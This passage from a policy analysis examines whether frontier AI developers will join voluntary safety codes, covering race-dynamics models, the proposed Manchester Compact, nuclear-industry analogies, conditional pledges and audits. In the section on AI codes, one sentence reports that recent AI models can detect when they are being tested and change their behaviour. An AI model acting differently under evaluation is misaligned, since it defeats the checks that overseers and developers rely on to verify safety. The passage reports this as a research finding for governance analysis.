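The main objection to the third premise is that AI developers are in a race. A developer that slows its research might lose its whole market to a rival that doesn't, whereas a clothing company that joins the Global Compact doesn't run that risk with rivals that stay out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race with three developers that each decide how much computing power to use to make their AI systems more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning the market but also raises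 the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of danger added up over the whole period. A developer that decides for itself accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or the share of value lost by waiting a month. *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule, the developers would accept the delay if *V* ≥ *r*. A developer deciding alone needs a higher *V* because it counts only its own share of the damage and also wants to beat the others. With Gan's figures, its threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% needed under a common rule.

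In this model, one developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than all three slowing down. If one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three slowed down.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. The 75% comes from a published scenario, and Gan set *κ* so that the developers would race. If the starting probability is 25% instead, a developer's threshold is about seven times the common one, which is still a large gap.

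Laboratory evidence also suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, the developers trying to catch up may be the hardest to recruit to a code. But companies may behave differently because they have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, which players in a simplified game do not.

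But rivalry doesn't always rule out restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only mutual restraint is stable. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other, so a code might help by changing those expectations. However, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

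The race between the United States and China also puts developers under pressure from their home governments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that China has accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. A developer that signs a code its own government dislikes could lose favour at home.

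Even so, companies don't always follow their governments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China declined to sign the governments' declaration at the Seoul summit, yet the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the companies' commitments there.

The third premise is partly true. Developers respond to publicity and to one another, as ordinary firms do. But the consequences of falling behind make the older findings a poor guide to how developers would respond to any code that would slow them down.

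### Do AI codes ask for comparable things?

Some of the findings hold for frontier AI developers. Like the Global Compact, the Hiroshima code combines broad commitments with a public report and has no means of enforcement.

The Joint Commitment may have been easier still. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that every signatory already had the four layers of control that it describes. That is probably an exaggeration, since the companies later set themselves deadlines to put some of those layers in place. But if the claim is roughly right, they signed for the familiar reason that they already did most of what the code called for.

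Other requests have no close parallel in the older codes. The Seoul commitments may oblige a developer to hold back a model, but the Global Compact doesn't ask companies to stop making their main product. Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can measure a chemical plant's emissions, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this, so a company that sincerely wants to comply may not know whether it has.

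However, the finding that fewer firms join more demanding codes doesn't depend on a code's subject, so it probably still applies. Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments similarly. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Companies would probably rank them in roughly the same order.

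### Is wide uptake what matters?

For most codes, wide uptake is a sensible aim because each firm that complies adds to the benefit. If 11 of 12 clothing brands stop buying from factories that use forced labour, workers at those brands' suppliers benefit whatever the twelfth brand does. Wide uptake also puts more pressure on firms that have not joined.

With advanced AI, a single non-member might cause harm that affects everyone. If each of 12 developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 22%. The table shows what happens if 11 developers join a code that cuts each member's risk to 0.2%.

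| The developer that stays out | Total risk before the code | Total risk after 11 join |
|---|---|---|
| As risky as the others (2%) | 22% | 4% |
| Much riskier than the others (10%) | 28% | 12% |

Uptake is 92% in both rows, but the remaining risk is three times as high in the second row. That row may be more realistic, because a reckless developer has the most to lose from joining. The example also leaves out the race between developers, in which one that hasn't joined might speed up once its rivals slow down.

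Even with a reckless outsider, though, the code cuts the risk by more than half, so one refusal doesn't make the other signatures worthless. The code's value depends on how much of the danger its members account for and how far they reduce it, and a count of signatures measures neither. For example, Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of the indicators they checked for the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. The fifth premise is the weakest.

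### Britain's planned G20 agreement

The next big test may be the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, where Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes leaders of the world's largest economies will agree a "Manchester Compact". He told the UN in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI safety, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

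IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that he has proposed:

- humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts should be able to assess how companies manage the risks;
- AI should benefit the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Florida in December 2026. But few people know what form the compact will take, and it will need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico analysis. Companies may not sign anything themselves, as with the G7's Hiroshima code.

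Research on why firms join codes offers little evidence about whether governments will agree on one. The G20's record suggests that its members could agree on a vague text. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of race or rivalry in discussions of AI governance. In September 2026 every G20 member, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines that the American government had proposed. But under those guidelines countries should avoid creating new AI regulators, so the unanimous endorsement is not a sign of support for stricter rules.

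The main doubt is whether the United States would take part. It stayed away from the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the summit's declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Respekt's Czech report *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI* says that on the day Burnham announced his plan, Trump told the UN he rejected any attempt at a global scheme to regulate AI. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. The present administration might accept a loose agreement of that kind, but almost certainly not one with international inspections.

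The National reports that Britain has also talked about a "coalition of the willing". Some potential members have already organised without Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that twenty countries and the EU, but not Britain, have called for measures to control frontier models. Such a coalition would leave out the home governments of nearly all the leading developers, though those developers would still want to sell to its members.

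If the compact does invite companies to sign, only some of the known predictors will help to forecast which of them do.

| Predictor | Does it vary among the developers? | Use for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Size and fame | Too little to matter | None |
| Industry | No | None |
| Home government's attitude | Yes | Good, with exceptions such as Zhipu |
| How much the text demands | No, but it will vary between drafts | Good |
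| Legal or commercial advantages | Depends on the text and on where each developer sells | Good, if the compact offers any |
| Direct recruitment by leaders | Yes | Fair |
| Rivals' decisions | Yes | Poor until the first few sign |
| Record with earlier AI codes | Yes | Good for broad pledges |

If the text is a short list of principles and the White House doesn't object, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably sign, since they joined all four codes that companies could sign. Most other American developers and Mistral probably would too. Burnham has already begun recruiting developers. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and planned to speak to Altman, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The four Chinese developers are much harder to predict, because only two of them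 joined the Seoul commitments.

If the compact gives outsiders real power to inspect companies, or limits how fast they can develop models, some developers will probably refuse to sign. Meta's response to the EU code makes it the most likely American company to refuse. American developers helped draft the Dumfries House Principles and praised the result, but probably didn't sign it, and they may do the same with the compact if the White House opposes it. The evidence covers only 12 firms and a handful of codes, which is too little to support a more exact forecast, such as a percentage for each company.

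### Aviation and nuclear power as a better comparison

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have been key to improving safety. It uses these lessons to make five recommendations for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in reducing the risks of frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources.

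The nuclear case looks more like frontier AI than the Global Compact does. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. INPO's inspections now affect what operators pay for cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, so the owner of a poorly run plant pays more even without an accident.

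American law also links the operators, because each has to contribute if a major accident at another operator's plant exhausts the private insurance. Reddy argues in a commentary on AI insurance that this gave every operator a stake in how safely the others ran their plants. If 12 AI developers had a similar arrangement and one of them caused $12 billion of uninsured damage, each would owe $1 billion. Each would therefore have a strong reason to find out what the others were doing.

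Arrangements like these suit a small group of closely linked firms. Unlike firms in an industry of 10,000, a dozen firms can monitor each other, and each is big enough to suffer substantially if an accident at one makes the public lose trust in the whole industry. The comparison also concerns how firms behave after joining, which matters more than how many join when one failure can hurt them all.

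The comparison with nuclear power also has serious weaknesses. American nuclear operators mostly supplied their own regions and weren't competing for each other's customers. Aircraft makers do compete, and Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case in which self-regulation failed, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. INPO can also turn to a federal regulator with the power to shut a plant, and no American agency has similar power over an AI model. Unlike AI developers, American nuclear operators did not need to persuade Chinese rivals to join their institute.

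Researchers may also choose only success stories. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that draws on nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety rules as quite optimistic. Researchers who start from industries with good safety records will find institutions that seem to work. They would learn more by also studying industries where a similar institute failed.

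Aviation and nuclear power are better guides than the studies of ordinary firms to making an AI code work, but those studies are more useful for predicting which terms will attract or deter members.

### Conditional pledges and outside audits

A conditional pledge takes effect only once certain rivals have also signed. Suppose each of five developers gains 2 for every developer that adopts a safety measure, including itself, and loses 4 if it adopts the measure. A developer that adopts it alone ends up 2 worse off, so nobody wants to go first. If all five adopt it, each ends up 6 better off.

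A pledge that binds only when all five have signed solves this problem. Signing early is safe, and a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 6. But this rule also gives every developer a veto. If the pledge takes effect with four signatures, no single developer can block it, but each would prefer to be the one that stays out, because that developer gets 8 instead of 6.

Which rivals have to sign matters just as much. If American developers make their pledge conditional on DeepSeek's signature, it may never take effect, but without that condition they may fear that DeepSeek will overtake them.

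A developer could also sign and then cheat. In Gan's model, each developer would gain by speeding up again after all had agreed to slow down. A pledge to slow down therefore needs some check on unreleased models, for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give about hidden models. Such a pledge might also raise the kind of antitrust problem that helped to break up the banks' climate alliance. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it works on safety, but that claim is more plausible for testing than for a joint slowdown.

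The evidence for outside audits is stronger. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program began to pollute less than non-members after certification became compulsory. The Joint Commitment's audits may be weaker because the commitment doesn't specify who will choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes.

Audits may do more to make developers cautious than to slow them down. Gan tests what happens if audits lead developers to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety research from 5% to 25%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. But the developers also race faster, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous, and this offsets part of the gain. The same increase in safety research lowers the probability to about 4% if developers also face a common limit on speed.

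Stricter audits may also keep some firms out. RAND, an American research institute, studied seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It warned that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. That matters less for a code meant only for the most advanced developers, nearly all of which can afford an audit.

### Legal advantages, purchasing and public promises

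Legal advantages are probably the most reliable way to get developers to join. The EU code gives only its signatories an easier route to compliance, and six of the 12 leading developers signed it in full despite American hostility to it. But such an advantage works only where a law already exists, and governments would have to pass one for the Manchester Compact to offer it.

Such advantages can also favour companies that are already ahead. Wang and colleagues report that companies accepted the 2023 White House commitments as a stopgap until regulations on the same issues came into force. AI Central argues that if Congress turns the Joint Commitment into law, its six signatories will in effect have written the rules in advance, and smaller competitors will have to pay for systems that the big companies already have. The concern is fair, though legislators could limit the problem by applying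 the rules only to the most capable models.

Governments could instead refuse to buy AI from developers that have not joined a code. Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Firms that sold to the UN were more likely to be in the Global Compact, and large customers helped spread ISO 14001. A purchasing requirement needs no new regulator, and a government can drop a supplier more easily than it can prosecute one. But it would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, because neither government is likely to buy much from the other country's developers. It would also have little effect on a company that gives its models away or sells mainly to consumers. If government contracts became important enough to developers, joining would no longer be voluntary in practice.

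Consumer-protection agencies could give companies more reason to keep their existing promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed on 30 September 2026, the day after the Joint Commitment, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation covers what the companies disclosed and how well they contained their AI agents, and the FTC plans to make executives testify.

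In the club model, this kind of enforcement raises the penalty for shirking. It could also discourage companies from joining, or encourage them to promise less. The Joint Commitment is only 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, so a regulator would have little to enforce. The threat of enforcement works best with promises that are easy to check, such as the deadlines the companies later accepted.

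The legal risk of signing a code also depends on who runs the FTC. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, so he may be readier to pursue a company for breaking a safety promise than to encourage others to make one. Developers that have signed many codes would then face more risk than those that have made no promises.
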